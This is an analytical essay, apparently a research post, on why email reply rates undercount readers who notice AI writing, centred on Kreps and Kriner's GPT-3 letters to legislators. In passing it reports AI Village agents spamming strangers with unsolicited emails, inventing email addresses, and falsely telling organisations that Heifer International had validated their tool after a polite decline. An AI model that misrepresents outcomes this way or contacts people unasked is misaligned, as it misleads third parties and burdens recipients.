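Zhu and Molnar varied how well participants knew Alex. In the uncertain group, the implied probability of AI was 18.4 per cent for the friend's thank-you and 20.2 per cent for the colleague's feedback. For the strangers, it was 23.8 per cent for the nanny and 14.3 per cent for the data analyst. Both pairs average about 19 per cent, so there is no sign that participants were more suspicious of strangers.

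But those strangers were applying for a job that the participant had to fill, not sending an uninvited sales pitch. Molnar writes that employers have already begun to discount cover letters because of AI, so the low figure for the data analyst is also a reason to doubt that the participants reacted as real recipients would. A survey participant sees only one letter and can't notice phrases that recur across the hundred applications an employer might read in a month.

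In an older experiment, Liu, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *Will AI Console Me when I Lose my Pet?*, showed people human-written emails that ranged from an unknown customer's question about growing tomatoes indoors to condolences for a dead pet. Participants who were told that AI had written or helped with the emails trusted the senders less. Whatever participants believed about AI, they tended to trust the more personal emails more. A stranger writing on business may therefore start with less trust for reasons unrelated to AI, and a recipient may delete a cold email simply because they dislike cold emails.

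Suspicion of AI in particular seems to depend heavily on the setting. Molnar told Dolan that he began the research after noticing that academics, who now have to watch for AI in students' work, were far warier than people outside universities. Amazon reviews show a similar contrast. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* analyses 863 critical reviews of 78 bestsellers, written without any researcher asking about AI. Of the 37 reviews of books about generative AI, 13 (35 per cent) accused the book of being AI-generated, compared with 25 of the 826 reviews (3 per cent) in the other seven categories, which included gardening and American history.

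A book about AI may make its readers think of AI writing, and they probably know what ChatGPT's writing looks like. These books may also contain more AI text, as many of them are self-published. We can't separate these explanations using the reviews. Some reviewers of gardening books were suspicious for reasons other than style, pointing to authors who didn't seem to exist or pictures that looked AI-generated. All of these people disliked a book enough to complain in public, so the percentages can't be applied to email.

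Office workers may also be becoming wary. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey in which 38 per cent of US desk workers said they had received "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to sort out its problems. The workers estimated they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. The survey doesn't show how many wondered about AI when the work arrived, but people who have lost hours this way have a reason to wonder next time.

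Recipients of automated outreach could be warier still. A programmer with a public blog, like those Wisp wrote to, probably knows LLM prose and may get several flattering emails from strangers every week. Such a reader is more like someone reading a book about generative AI than like a survey participant imagining a thank-you from a friend. Zhu and Molnar's near-zero figure is good evidence about an isolated, pleasant message that the reader has no reason to distrust, but for cold email it is more likely to be too low than too high. It may also be out of date, since the second experiment ran around mid-2025 and Molnar expects that attitudes could shift as people become more aware of AI.

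The imaginary situations could have lowered or raised suspicion. Participants had nothing to lose by trusting Alex and no earlier emails from Alex to compare with this one. But they were reading carefully for a researcher, and a busy person might skim the same email and notice less.

Zhu and Molnar also measured what people thought of the sender, which doesn't always predict what those people will do. In *The effects of perceived AI use on content perceptions*, Rae (2024) showed people human-written news, travel tips, health information and jokes, and told some of them that AI had written or helped with the material. Those who believed AI was involved thought less of the creator but judged the content no differently. A developer who suspects AI wrote a sales email may likewise think less of the sender but still click the link because the product looks useful.

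## Why replies undercount the people who noticed

Suppose 1,000 people read an AI-written email, 66 of them reply, and two of the replies complain about AI. The sender concludes that about 3 per cent of readers noticed. That follows only if people who notice tell the sender, people who reply are like people who don't, and anyone who replies without mentioning AI believes a person wrote the email. Raymond Yeh's claim that no recipient detected the AI in his outreach emails depends on the same assumptions, although he never stated them.

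### Whether people who notice would say so

Telling a stranger that AI wrote their email is an accusation, and people avoid making accusations even when they have to give an answer. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, had 510 people each read one statement about somebody's weekend plans and decide whether it was true. These judges earned 50 pence for a correct answer. They knew that half of all the statements were lies and that an accusation would put the writer's bonus at risk. Only 19 per cent called their statement a lie. A judge who had no idea could expect the same pay from either answer, so they could spare the writer without reducing their own expected earnings.

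Some of the judges may simply have believed what they read. In another arm, von Schenk and colleagues showed every judge the verdict of a lie-detection algorithm that was right about two-thirds of the time. When it labelled the statement a lie, 60 per cent of the judges still didn't accuse the writer. Nobody had told them how reliable the algorithm was, so they may have doubted its verdict as well as disliked making an accusation. The experiment can't separate these motives, but an email recipient who feels either of them can close the email without replying.

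Telling someone that their message seems AI-written also sounds rude. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 74 school and university students in Vermont and showed them a short conversation in which one person remarks "this feels very chatgpt". Some students took this as a put-down of the other person rather than an observation about the text. A recipient who wants to stay on good terms with the sender therefore has a reason to leave the suspicion out of their reply.

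Even where flagging AI text is part of the work, a few people do most of the flagging. Morgenstern and colleagues also collected the 11,882 tags that editors of English Wikipedia placed on pages they suspected of containing AI text between October 2024 and September 2026. Three of the 797 editors placed about 70 per cent of the tags that the researchers could trace to an editor. Nobody knows how many other people noticed AI text and moved on. If those three had stopped tagging and nobody had taken over, the count would have fallen by about two-thirds, even though readers would have noticed just as much AI text.

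Some recipients complain to people other than the sender. *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* describes a survey of US desk workers by BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab. Of those who had received workslop from a colleague, 54 per cent were annoyed, 42 per cent thought the sender less trustworthy, and nearly a third were less willing to work with that person again. According to Fortune (2025), a third tell their teammates about it, and the sender may never hear of this. These recipients also had a practical reason to complain, because somebody had to fix the work. People have less reason to speak up about a competent email that creates no extra work for them.

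Other recipients unsubscribe without saying why. In a December 2025 survey of 1,007 US consumers by the software company Adobe, 18 per cent said they had unsubscribed from a marketing email because they suspected AI had written it. The company that sent the email had no way to distinguish these people from those who unsubscribed out of boredom. The 18 per cent can't be turned into a rate for one campaign, because it covers every marketing email the respondents could remember and some of their suspicions were probably wrong.

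Employers who ask their staff to report scam emails have the same difficulty. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (2021) points out that an employee may recognise a phishing email, one that imitates a trusted sender to steal passwords or money, and still not report it. A blogger who recognises a flattering email as machine-written has even less reason to tell the stranger who sent it.

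### Whether people who reply resemble people who don't

Noticing that AI wrote a message can be the reason a recipient doesn't reply. In the May 2026 post that Willison quotes, the investor Paul Graham discusses emails from founders and writes that once you realise AI wrote something, "it's hard not to ignore it". He adds that getting such an email feels like being lied to and makes him think less of its author. He has nothing against AI in general and, according to The Decoder's report on his post, wants people to use it "in the right way".

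Graham's post is testimony that some people notice and say nothing to the sender, but we can't estimate from it how common they are, because he is one investor with an unusual inbox and gives no numbers. We also know about him only because he chose to post. When someone deletes the same kind of email and never mentions it, nobody else knows they noticed.

How far this distorts the replies depends on three quantities. Let *d* be the share of readers who detect the AI, *r*₁ the share of those detectors who reply, and *r*₀ the share of the other readers who reply. Detectors who reply then make up *d* × *r*₁ of all readers, and other people who reply make up (1 − *d*) × *r*₀. So:

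share of repliers who noticed = *d*·*r*₁ / (*d*·*r*₁ + (1 − *d*)·*r*₀)

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 readers detect the AI and 1 per cent of them reply, while 15 per cent of the other 400 reply. The sender gets 66 replies, 6 of them from people who noticed. That is 9 per cent of replies, although 60 per cent of readers noticed. If two of those six people mention AI, the sender sees it mentioned in only 3 per cent of replies. Most of the drop from 60 per cent to 3 occurs because people who notice are less likely to reply, not because those who do reply are too polite to mention it.

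The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy. Zhu and Molnar's University of Michigan experiments, in which uninformed readers judged senders as if a person had written the message, suggest that a 60 per cent detection rate is far too high for an isolated, pleasant email. But replies are at least as misleading when few people notice. If only 50 of the 1,000 readers detect the AI and the reply rates stay the same, detectors make up 5 per cent of readers and about 0.35 per cent of repliers. There is about a 60 per cent chance that none of those 50 replies, in which case the sender could truthfully report that nobody who wrote back had noticed anything.

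The formula is easier to interpret as odds, meaning the number of people who noticed for each person who didn't:

odds among repliers = odds among readers × (*r*₁ / *r*₀)

In the first example, the odds among readers are 600 detectors to 400 others, or 1.5. Multiplying by 1/15 gives 0.1, which matches the 6 detectors and 60 others among the replies. Only the ratio of the two reply rates matters, so if a duller subject line halved both, there would be 33 replies and detectors would still have sent 9 per cent of them. A bigger campaign doesn't remove the bias. With 100,000 readers, the sender would get 6,600 replies and a much more precise estimate, but it would still be about 9 per cent when 60 per cent of readers had noticed.

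In the next table, only the detectors' reply rate changes. There are still 600 detectors, and 15 per cent of the other 400 readers still reply.

| Detectors who reply | All replies | Replies from detectors | Share of repliers who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 66 | 6 | 9% |
| 5% | 90 | 30 | 33% |
| 15% | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| 20% | 180 | 120 | 67% |

If people who notice that a language model wrote an email reply as often as everyone else, the people who reply are a fair sample in this respect. That could happen if readers don't care who wrote the email, or if their job obliges them to answer everything. But the sender still has to find out who noticed, and some of those people may not say. If 150 people reply, 90 of them noticed, and a third of those 90 mention AI, the sender sees 30 mentions in 150 replies, or 20 per cent, although 60 per cent noticed.

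If noticing makes people angry enough to write back, the bias in who replies reverses. If 20 per cent of the people who noticed reply, they make up 67 per cent of repliers, which is more than their share of readers. Even then, the sender would overestimate detection only if more than nine in ten of those who noticed and replied mentioned AI.

People reacted with similar anger in December 2025 to emails from AI Village, a project that gives AI agents their own computers and open-ended goals. Told to do random acts of kindness, the agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to developers and educators. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) gives a timeline of the week, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised and which may contain mistakes. According to the timeline, most of the emails got no reply. It records one warm reply, from a chair-caning business, and complaints from the programmers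 Guido van Rossum and Dan Abramov. Van Rossum replied "Stop", and Abramov asked the agents to tell "the entire village" that spamming people is not a kindness.

The thank-you email that infuriated Rob Pike was one of these, and *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) shows that it came from an address beginning with the model's name. If the other emails were as open about their source, almost everyone who read one knew a model had sent it, so the episode can't show whether people who know reply more often than people who don't. It does show that annoyance can prompt a reply. How often it does presumably depends on the email, since a sales pitch is easy to delete and a model's thanks for your life's work may be harder to ignore.

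### The bombers that did not return

The standard example of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the version told by the mathematics magazine Plus, researchers at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group examined bombers that had returned from missions over Europe and found most of the damage on the wings and tail. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the obvious response, reinforcing those parts, was mistaken because the researchers had looked only at planes that survived. Planes hit in more vulnerable places had crashed, so their damage was not counted.

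The mathematician Bill Casselman looked for evidence of this story in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* and found that Wald's wartime memoranda are highly technical and give the military no advice about armour. He at first called most of the story "plausible reconstruction". Then another statistician pointed him to a published note, also quoted in Conversable Economist (2020), by W. Allen Wallis, who had run the research group. Wallis recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. Wald had assumed, on good evidence, that enemy fire hit all parts of the planes evenly, so a part with few holes on returning planes was probably a dangerous place to be hit. The reasoning in the popular story is therefore Wald's, though the scene in which he corrects the generals may not have happened.

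The memoranda also contain a method for estimating what happened to the missing planes. In the example Casselman works through, 400 planes went out and 380 came back. Of these, 320 had no hits, 32 had one, 20 had two, 4 had three, 2 had four and 2 had five. The 60 damaged planes had taken 102 hits and still returned, so anyone who studied only the returning planes might conclude that being hit was harmless.

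Wald assumed that enemy fire had caused all 20 losses. In the simplest version of his method, a plane survives each hit with the same probability, *q*. The 32 planes that returned with one hit are then what remains of 32/*q* planes that would have taken exactly one hit if the bullets had been dummies. The 20 planes with two hits are what remains of 20/*q*², because each of them had to survive twice. Adding up all such planes must give 80, the number that did not come back untouched:

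32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

The solution is about 0.85, so each hit had roughly a 15 per cent chance of bringing the plane down. Wald calculated this from the damage to the planes that returned, the number sent out, and an assumption about why the others were missing.

A sender can't make the same assumption about missing replies. Casselman remarks that the lost bombers could in principle all have run out of petrol, but that this was extremely unlikely. Emails, however, usually go unanswered for reasons unrelated to whether the reader noticed the AI. In the 1,000-reader example, 340 of the 400 people who didn't notice it also failed to reply.

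Survey researchers know a close relative of this problem as nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from people who don't. Applied to emails, it can be written as:

error = share who did not reply × (share of repliers who noticed − share of non-repliers who noticed)

In the example, 594 of the 934 people who did not reply had noticed, or 63.6 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent of those who replied. The error from counting only replies is 0.934 × (9.1 − 63.6), or about −51 percentage points, which gives an estimate of 9 per cent when the true figure is 60. If both groups had noticed equally often, the error would be zero however low the reply rate. But because 93 per cent of people did not reply, the error is nearly as large as the difference between the groups.

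Pollsters often correct for nonresponse by weighting. If too few young people answer, the pollster counts each young person's answer more heavily, which works as long as the young people who answered resemble those who did not. A sender could weight replies by age, country and job title in the same way, but this would not correct the undercount. Among programmers of the same age in the same country, those who recognised that an AI wrote the email would still be more likely to have deleted it.

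Statisticians describe a sample of replies as selected on the outcome, because whether recipients noticed affects whether they reply. Collecting more replies doesn't remove this bias, so a researcher has to question some of the people who didn't reply or settle for a range of possible answers.

### Whether a reply shows belief in a human author

People do respond to things they think a machine made. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) reports that participants were generally less willing to share social media posts the more they believed AI had generated them, but there were many exceptions. The researchers picked out 50 posts that participants thought were almost certainly AI-generated but were still quite willing to share, with an average sharing score of 0.65. Another 50 posts that seemed just as likely to be AI-generated scored 0.05. Participants found the first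 group more moving and trustworthy, and its pictures fitted the words better.

Although sharing a post differs from answering an email, a reader can separate the source from the content in both, as Julien Danjou did when he kept writing to the AI agent "Elif". A developer who needs a blogging tool may likewise ask about the price without caring whether a person or an AI wrote the pitch. That reply shows interest in the tool, but it doesn't prove that the imitation succeeded.

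Some people reply only to be polite. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes an earlier AI Village project in which agents emailed charities about a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits. One charity, Heifer International, answered, and two of its representatives separately turned the agents down. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach" and must therefore have reviewed the tool, then told the other agents that this was "social proof". Within tens of emails, the agents were telling other organisations that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world.

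The misreading is extreme, but a human sender can make a milder version of it. Many people would write "Thanks for your kind words, but we're not looking for anything at the moment" to a person, to a program, or to a sender they were unsure about, so the reply gives almost no evidence of which they had in mind.

The person who replies may also not be the person the sender hoped to convince. An assistant may handle a chief executive's email, and a support team may thank everyone who writes in. When the assistant replies, the chief executive hasn't been fooled and may not know the email exists.

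In some cases a message gets a reply without any person having read it. *my bot pen pal* (2026) describes checking an inbox for responses to a newsletter. Most were out-of-office notices or spam, with an occasional thoughtful reply. The longest and most attentive replies came from "Hector", who always responded within seconds with something interesting to say about the newsletter. The writer searched for Hector's email address and found that it belonged to an AI assistant service whose agents answer email. An AI sales program that wrote to Hector might get the warmest reply of its campaign, even though no person had read either message.

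### Other reasons for silence

Many recipients never see the email, so they cannot notice anything about it. TechRadar's *Email is at an inflection point* cites figures from the web-hosting company Hostinger showing that only 44 per cent of emails reached its customers' inboxes in January 2026. Filters had marked the rest as suspicious, unsafe or malicious. The total includes many criminal emails, so an ordinary company's emails should reach the inbox more often, but a sender who assumes that every email arrived will be wrong.

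Recipients may also leave a delivered email unopened. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), staff at an American university opened about 35 per cent of the simulated phishing emails for which the system tracked opening. An unanswered email there was therefore more likely to have gone unread than to have raised suspicion.

As a rough illustration, suppose both of these rates applied to the example campaign. Reaching 1,000 readers would take about 6,470 sent emails, of which about 2,850 would reach an inbox. The same 66 replies would then be 6.6 per cent of readers, 2.3 per cent of the emails that reached an inbox, and 1 per cent of those sent. The last figure mostly reflects spam filters and unopened mail rather than how people reacted.

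A bad address list can widen the gap further. In the two weeks that Tekofsky describes, the agents running on Claude tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. They had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Two replies would be a reply rate of 0.7 per cent for 300 attempts, but 5 per cent for 40 delivered emails.

Filters and bad addresses lower the reply rate, but they probably have little to do with whether a person could have spotted the AI, so they don't change the mix of people who reply. Lack of interest is harder to separate from detection because the two can occur together. Someone who gets ten similar pitches a week is likely to be both tired of them and good at recognising the style. If that person deletes the email, it may be impossible to tell which was the reason, and they may not know themselves.

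### What a reply rate does measure

A reply rate is a good measure of how many replies a campaign gets if the sender excludes automatic answers and counts only delivered emails. A company can use it to decide how many people it needs to handle the responses and to work out the cost of each reply. At the 20 cents per email that Yeh paid, a 5 per cent reply rate means each reply costs 4 dollars, including replies like van Rossum's.

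A study with a second arm can also use reply rates to test whether one kind of email draws more answers than another. Researchers have done this with AI-written and human-written letters to American state legislators. Senders can measure this effect without knowing what any recipient believed.

Summary figures can look healthy despite considerable suspicion. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that the Amazon book with the most accusations averaged 4.1 stars out of 5, although half of the critical reviews in the sample said that AI had written it.

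Replies can be even less informative than reviews, because people who ignore a message leave no record of why. In the example, 600 readers detected the AI and 1 per cent of them replied, so 6 of the 66 replies came from people who noticed, and 2 of those say so. The same replies could have come from a campaign in which only 60 readers detected the AI and 10 per cent of them replied, along with about 6.4 per cent of the other 940. The reply rate is 6.6 per cent in both campaigns, but ten times as many people noticed in the first.

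## What a comparison of reply rates can and cannot show

Raymond Yeh's campaign had no human-written emails to compare with. The obvious fix is to send both kinds and randomly choose who gets which. Spam filters, unopened mail and lack of interest would then reduce replies by about the same proportion in both groups. But using the difference between the groups to estimate how many people noticed the AI requires further assumptions, which can't be confirmed from reply rates.

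### Letters to every state legislator

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University ran this kind of test on American state legislators in 2020 to find out whether somebody could fake public opinion with a language model. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission had received 21.7 million comments on its plans for internet regulation. Officials could tell that something was wrong because only 6 per cent of them were unique, but a language model can word each comment differently.

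Blackwood (2023) reports in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* that undergraduates from the student-run Cornell Political Union wrote letters to legislators about reproductive rights, policing, taxes, gun control, health and education, taking a left-wing or right-wing position. Kreps and Kriner then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, on 12 letters, one for each side of each issue. They had it produce 100 new letters for each of these 12 positions, or 1,200 in all.

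According to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023), Kreps and Kriner invented the senders, making up their names from official lists of common first names and surnames. They also called about 30 legislators' offices beforehand to ask how much email arrived each week, so that they could space the letters to avoid being flagged as spam. A program then sent about 7,100 legislators a letter every other day, for a total of 32,398. Each legislator got about five, on average half written by students and half by GPT-3.

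The legislators answered 17.3 per cent of the letters written by students and 15.4 per cent of those written by GPT-3. If the two groups were the same size, the students' letters got about 2,800 replies and GPT-3's got about 2,500. The difference of 1.9 percentage points is statistically significant. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1.1 to 2.7 points, assuming the letters are independent.

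Kreps and Kriner break the result down by issue in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. The two kinds of letter had nearly the same reply rate on gun control and health. GPT-3's letters had a higher reply rate on education, though the difference could be due to chance. Their reply rate was about 4 percentage points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

Kreps and Kriner use the reply rate to measure how credible the letters were. They assumed that legislators, being busy, "would not respond to a message that was clearly robotic or nonsensical" and would prefer to answer real constituents. They conclude that, on the three issues where the AI letters did as well or better, GPT-3's writing was "almost indistinguishable in the eyes of state legislative offices" from a person's.

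Even if the assumption is correct and offices never answer a clearly robotic letter, a reply shows only that the office did not find the letter clearly robotic. Somebody there may still have found it odd. It can make sense for a legislator to answer a letter that is probably fake, because answering takes a few minutes and ignoring a real voter may lose a vote.

GPT-3 wrote one legislator a right-wing letter on gun control in the name of Rebecca Johnson, who described herself as a single father. The legislator's reply, which Gothamist reproduces, began "Hello Rebecca, I am confused" and asked whether that was really the sender's name, since some names can belong to a man or a woman. The legislator also agreed with Rebecca about gun rights and asked to meet in person. The letter counts as a success for GPT-3 because it got a reply, even though the legislator noticed the model's mistake and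 pointed it out.

Kreps and Kriner's other example of a muddled letter, written in the voice of a rifle owner who seemed to change sides partway through, was also about gun control, and they say that GPT-3 had particular trouble with the right-wing position on this issue. Yet gun control was one of the two issues with almost no gap in reply rates. Perhaps very few of the letters contained such mistakes, or perhaps legislators noticed them and replied anyway.

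### How many noticed, under different assumptions

The 15.4 per cent combines replies from readers who detected the AI with replies from readers who didn't. As before, *d* is the share of readers who detected it, *r*₁ is their reply rate and *r*₀ is the reply rate of the others, with both rates now in per cent:

15.4 = (1 − *d*) × *r*₀ + *d* × *r*₁

Solving for *d* gives:

*d* = (*r*₀ − 15.4) / (*r*₀ − *r*₁)

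Kreps and Kriner measured neither *r*₀ nor *r*₁. We can use the human arm's reply rate, 17.3%, as *r*₀ if readers like an undetected AI letter exactly as much as a student's letter and never suspect the students' letters of being AI-written. The experiment provides no similar substitute for *r*₁, so estimating a detection rate requires guessing *r*₁.

The simplest assumption is that people who detect the AI never reply, which makes *d* 1.9 / 17.3, or 11 per cent. The next table shows how this figure changes under other assumptions.

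| Assumption | *r*₀ | *r*₁ | Implied share who detected the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected AI letters are duller than the students' and draw 15.4% | 15.4 | 0 | 0% |
| Detectors never reply, all else equal | 17.3 | 0 | 11% |
| Detectors reply half as often as others | 17.3 | 8.65 | 22% |
| Undetected AI letters would draw 20% | 20 | 0 | 23% |
| Readers also suspect 20% of the human letters and ignore them | 21.6 | 0 | 29% |
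| Readers also suspect 52% of the human letters and ignore them | 35.8 | 0 | 57% |
| Detectors reply 89% as often as others | 17.3 | 15.4 | 100% |

The same two reply rates could therefore occur whether every legislator noticed the AI writing or none did. The last row requires only a slight reluctance to answer. If legislators who recognised AI writing replied to 15.4 per cent of it, because they thought a real voter might have used a program to write the letter, the result would have been the same.

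If detection does not affect whether people reply, *r*₀ and *r*₁ are equal and the formula divides by zero. The 1.9-point gap must then have some other cause, and the reply rates contain no information about detection.

To see how the rows on suspected human letters are calculated, suppose readers wrongly suspect a fifth of the students' letters and answer none of those. The students' overall reply rate of 17.3 per cent then comes entirely from the other four-fifths, so the reply rate for those letters must be 17.3 / 0.8 = 21.6 per cent. Using this figure as *r*₀, the reply rate for unsuspected letters, raises the calculated share of AI letters that readers detected to 29 per cent.

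The 52 per cent comes from the non-experts in Russell and colleagues' detection study, who flagged 51.7 per cent of human articles and 56.7 per cent of AI ones as AI-written. If legislators' offices had suspected letters at those two rates and ignored every letter they suspected, GPT-3's letters would have had a reply rate of 15.5 per cent, almost exactly their actual rate. The offices would have suspected more than half of the AI letters, but the gap in replies would have been small because they could barely tell the two kinds apart. When people ignore everything they suspect, the gap depends on the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so it can be small whether both rates are low or both are high.

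Some offices may also have a policy of answering all their mail. If a tenth of them did, they would add 10 points to the reply rate in each arm. The offices that chose what to answer would then account for 7.3 points in the human arm and 5.4 in the AI arm, a drop of 26 per cent instead of 11. If readers in both kinds of office were equally likely to detect AI-written letters, the detection rate would be 26 per cent.

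These figures do not account for chance. If the true gap were 1.1 or 2.7 points, the 11 per cent would become about 6 or 16 per cent. A much larger experiment would narrow that range but would not help anyone choose between the rows of the table.

The formula can give impossible results when applied to single issues. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, a gap of 4 points and a human reply rate near 17.3 per cent imply, under the simplest assumption, that 23 per cent of readers detected the AI letters. On education the AI letters got more replies than the students' letters, so the implied detection rate is negative. Either this happened by chance or readers liked those AI letters more, in which case 17.3 per cent was the wrong stand-in for *r*₀.

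### Readers may simply prefer one text

An AI letter and a human letter differ in more than authorship. Kreps and Kriner print the openings of two right-wing letters about guns, one by a student and one by GPT-3. The student is "appalled" by a television interview and implores the legislator to oppose any ban. The GPT-3 letter opens with a hope that it finds the legislator well and thanks for all the work done in a time of national turmoil. A legislator might answer the student's letter because it is specific and heartfelt, or GPT-3's because it is polite, without thinking about who wrote either one.

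The small number of human texts makes this more serious. If the 12 letters that trained GPT-3 were also the only letters in the human arm, the comparison on each issue rests on two of them, each sent to well over a thousand offices. One tedious letter about education could then explain why GPT-3 did better on that issue, and sending the same letter to more offices would not rule this out. A fair test of AI writing against student writing would need many students' letters on each issue, since Kreps and Kriner had many of GPT-3's.

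Newer models also differ from human writers in tone. *Email in the Era of LLMs* describes a game in which players act as a human resources officer and write emails to resolve awkward situations at work. When other LLMs judged the emails, those written by LLMs succeeded 48 to 54 per cent of the time and those written by people 23.5 per cent. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) gives examples of how models changed players' drafts in the same kind of exercise. One player had written "you're both fired", and the rewritten email opened warmly. Most of the other rewrites were also more formal and more empathetic than the drafts. LLM judges may favour LLM prose, so the success rates are weak evidence about human recipients, although people plausibly prefer the politer email too.

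In *Sound Like Me*, Edelman and Ngwe tested a Microsoft feature that drafts emails in a user's own style by learning from the user's sent messages. Users who were shown a human-written message and the AI's rewrite of it said they would rather receive the rewrite. If recipients act on that preference, AI emails that nobody detects will draw more replies than human ones. A sender could then see equal reply rates for AI and human emails even if many recipients noticed the AI and deleted the email, because the better writing gained as many replies from other recipients as detection lost.

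Many senders care only about the total effect. Chicago Booth's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* reports on experiments with an online wine shop's daily marketing emails. In one, emails from an LLM that had learned from the company's most successful messages did about as well as emails written by people, and cost far less. The shop can reasonably switch to AI on this evidence. But its customers probably never thought a person was writing to them individually each day, so their purchases don't show whether they could tell that an LLM wrote the emails.

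Political scientists have long used reply rates in the same way. Kreps and Kriner borrowed their method from studies that look for discrimination by sending legislators identical requests under different names. For *Legislator Responsiveness to Racialized Constituencies in Mexico* (2025), Múzquiz and Alcocer wrote to all 626 members of Mexico's federal legislature as invented constituents with Indigenous, Mestiza or European-White identities. The Indigenous names drew more replies, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

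In a study of discrimination, the reply itself matters, because a constituent who gets no answer has lost something whatever the legislator was thinking. Kreps and Kriner use the reply as a sign of what the legislator believed, which requires a further inference. The Mexican result also suggests that noticing does not always lower the reply rate, since legislators who replied more often to Indigenous constituents had presumably noticed their names.

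### Invented senders in both arms

Kreps and Kriner used fictitious senders in both arms, which is good design for comparing two kinds of writing. But the comparison can't show whether anybody spotted a fake sender. A legislator who looked for Rebecca Johnson on the electoral roll and didn't find her would ignore the letter whether a student or GPT-3 had written it. Such discoveries would lower both reply rates without showing up in the gap between them.

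Suppose that 30 per cent of offices worked out that these constituents did not exist and ignored all their letters. The remaining offices would then have answered 24.7 per cent of the students' letters and 22 per cent of GPT-3's. If readers who recognise AI text never reply, that again implies that 11 per cent of readers in those offices recognised it. In total, readers would have recognised about 38 per cent of the AI letters as fake, because of either the sender or the text. Only a third arm, with students writing to their own representatives under their own names, could have shown how many replies were lost because the senders were invented.

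Recognising that a constituent is invented doesn't count as detection here, because a person could also have written the letter. The same may be true of most of the 11 per cent. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, few state legislators can have known that a program could write such letters. Staff who thought a letter sounded wrong had more familiar explanations, such as a lobbying group's template or a crank. If suspicion was the reason GPT-3 lost 300 or so replies, staff probably sensed that the letter was somehow not genuine.

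Each office also got several letters within about ten days. A strange AI letter could have made the staff wary of the next unfamiliar name, even when a student had written that letter. This would lower the reply rate for human letters, so the gap between the two rates would understate the effect of the AI text. A researcher can avoid this by comparing only the first letter each office received.

Sending only one letter to each state legislator would leave about 3,550 letters in each arm instead of 16,200. The margin of error on the 1.9-point gap would grow from ±0.8 points to ±1.7, so Kreps and Kriner could easily have missed the difference.

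### What legislators said afterwards

After the experiment, Kreps and Kriner told some of the legislators about it and asked what they thought. Blackwood reports that several said they spot fake emails by their lack of geographical markers, the references to local places and concerns that a real constituent would be likely to make. Some said their districts are so small that they can tell a fake from the name. Kreps found it heartening that many knew their constituents' voices and thought the AI letters sounded nothing like them.

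Like the reply to Rebecca Johnson, these comments are direct evidence that some legislators noticed something, and they don't fit easily with the claim that the letters were almost indistinguishable. But the comments are hard to weigh because the legislators already knew that a machine had written some of the letters. People easily find signs of AI once somebody tells them to expect it, as Nakano and colleagues' participants did. A legislator who says in hindsight that the letters sounded wrong may be sincere, but may not have thought so when first reading them.

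The comments also don't come from a random sample of legislators. Kreps and Kriner contacted only some of them, and those with a method for catching fakes had more reason to describe it than those who had been fooled. Others had no chance to comment. In *There Probably Needs to Be a Law*, a column against the experiment, Erickson mentions a state representative named Linville who had asked Kreps for answers and received no response. We can't turn the comments into a detection rate without knowing how many people Kreps and Kriner asked and how many of those said they had noticed nothing.

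Most of the cues also point to an invented constituent more than to AI. The students' letters went to offices all over the country, so they presumably also had few local details, and their senders' names were just as unfamiliar. Legislators who relied on these cues would have rejected letters in both arms. The contradictory letters, such as Rebecca's, are an exception because they contained mistakes a student would be unlikely to make.

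### Why the result may not hold today

The experiment is out of date as evidence of how well models write. GPT-3 could contradict its female persona within one sentence, and Kreps and Kriner expected such mistakes to become rarer. A current model could also look up each district and mention its roads and schools, which would remove the cue that legislators named most readily.

Readers have also changed. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload*, a summary of a Guardian report from November 2026, says that about half of the emails to one Labour MP's office now involve some form of AI. Staff in such an office know what AI letters look like and expect them. They also know that many come from real constituents who wanted help with the wording, so they have good reason to answer letters they recognise as AI-written.

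Recipients may also use AI to write their replies. Davey (2026), in *The Slop Gap*, notes that MPs have faced criticism for using AI to help answer constituents. An office that drafts replies with AI could answer many letters that nobody has read closely, which would make a high reply rate even weaker evidence that the letters convinced a person.

If somebody repeated the experiment now and the gap disappeared, the reply rates alone would not show why. Letters written by models might have become undetectable, staff might have come to suspect every well-written letter, or staff might no longer care whether AI had helped.

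Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, take the original result at face value, citing it as showing that legislators "largely cannot distinguish" machine-written messages from human ones. Kreps and Kriner did establish that GPT-3's letters drew nearly as many replies as students' letters. That was worrying enough in 2020, because somebody who wants to flood a legislature with fake opinion needs the letters to get attention, and 15.4 per cent of GPT-3's letters got an answer.

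### Emails between colleagues

*Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, July 2026) reports a field experiment with a current model, GPT-5. Over three weeks, 121 employees of six companies sent 16,880 work emails. Each employee wrote some emails unaided, had GPT-5 rewrite others in a playful tone, and had it rewrite the rest in a professional tone. Because every employee took part in all three conditions, a naturally charming or widely ignored sender could not bias the comparison.

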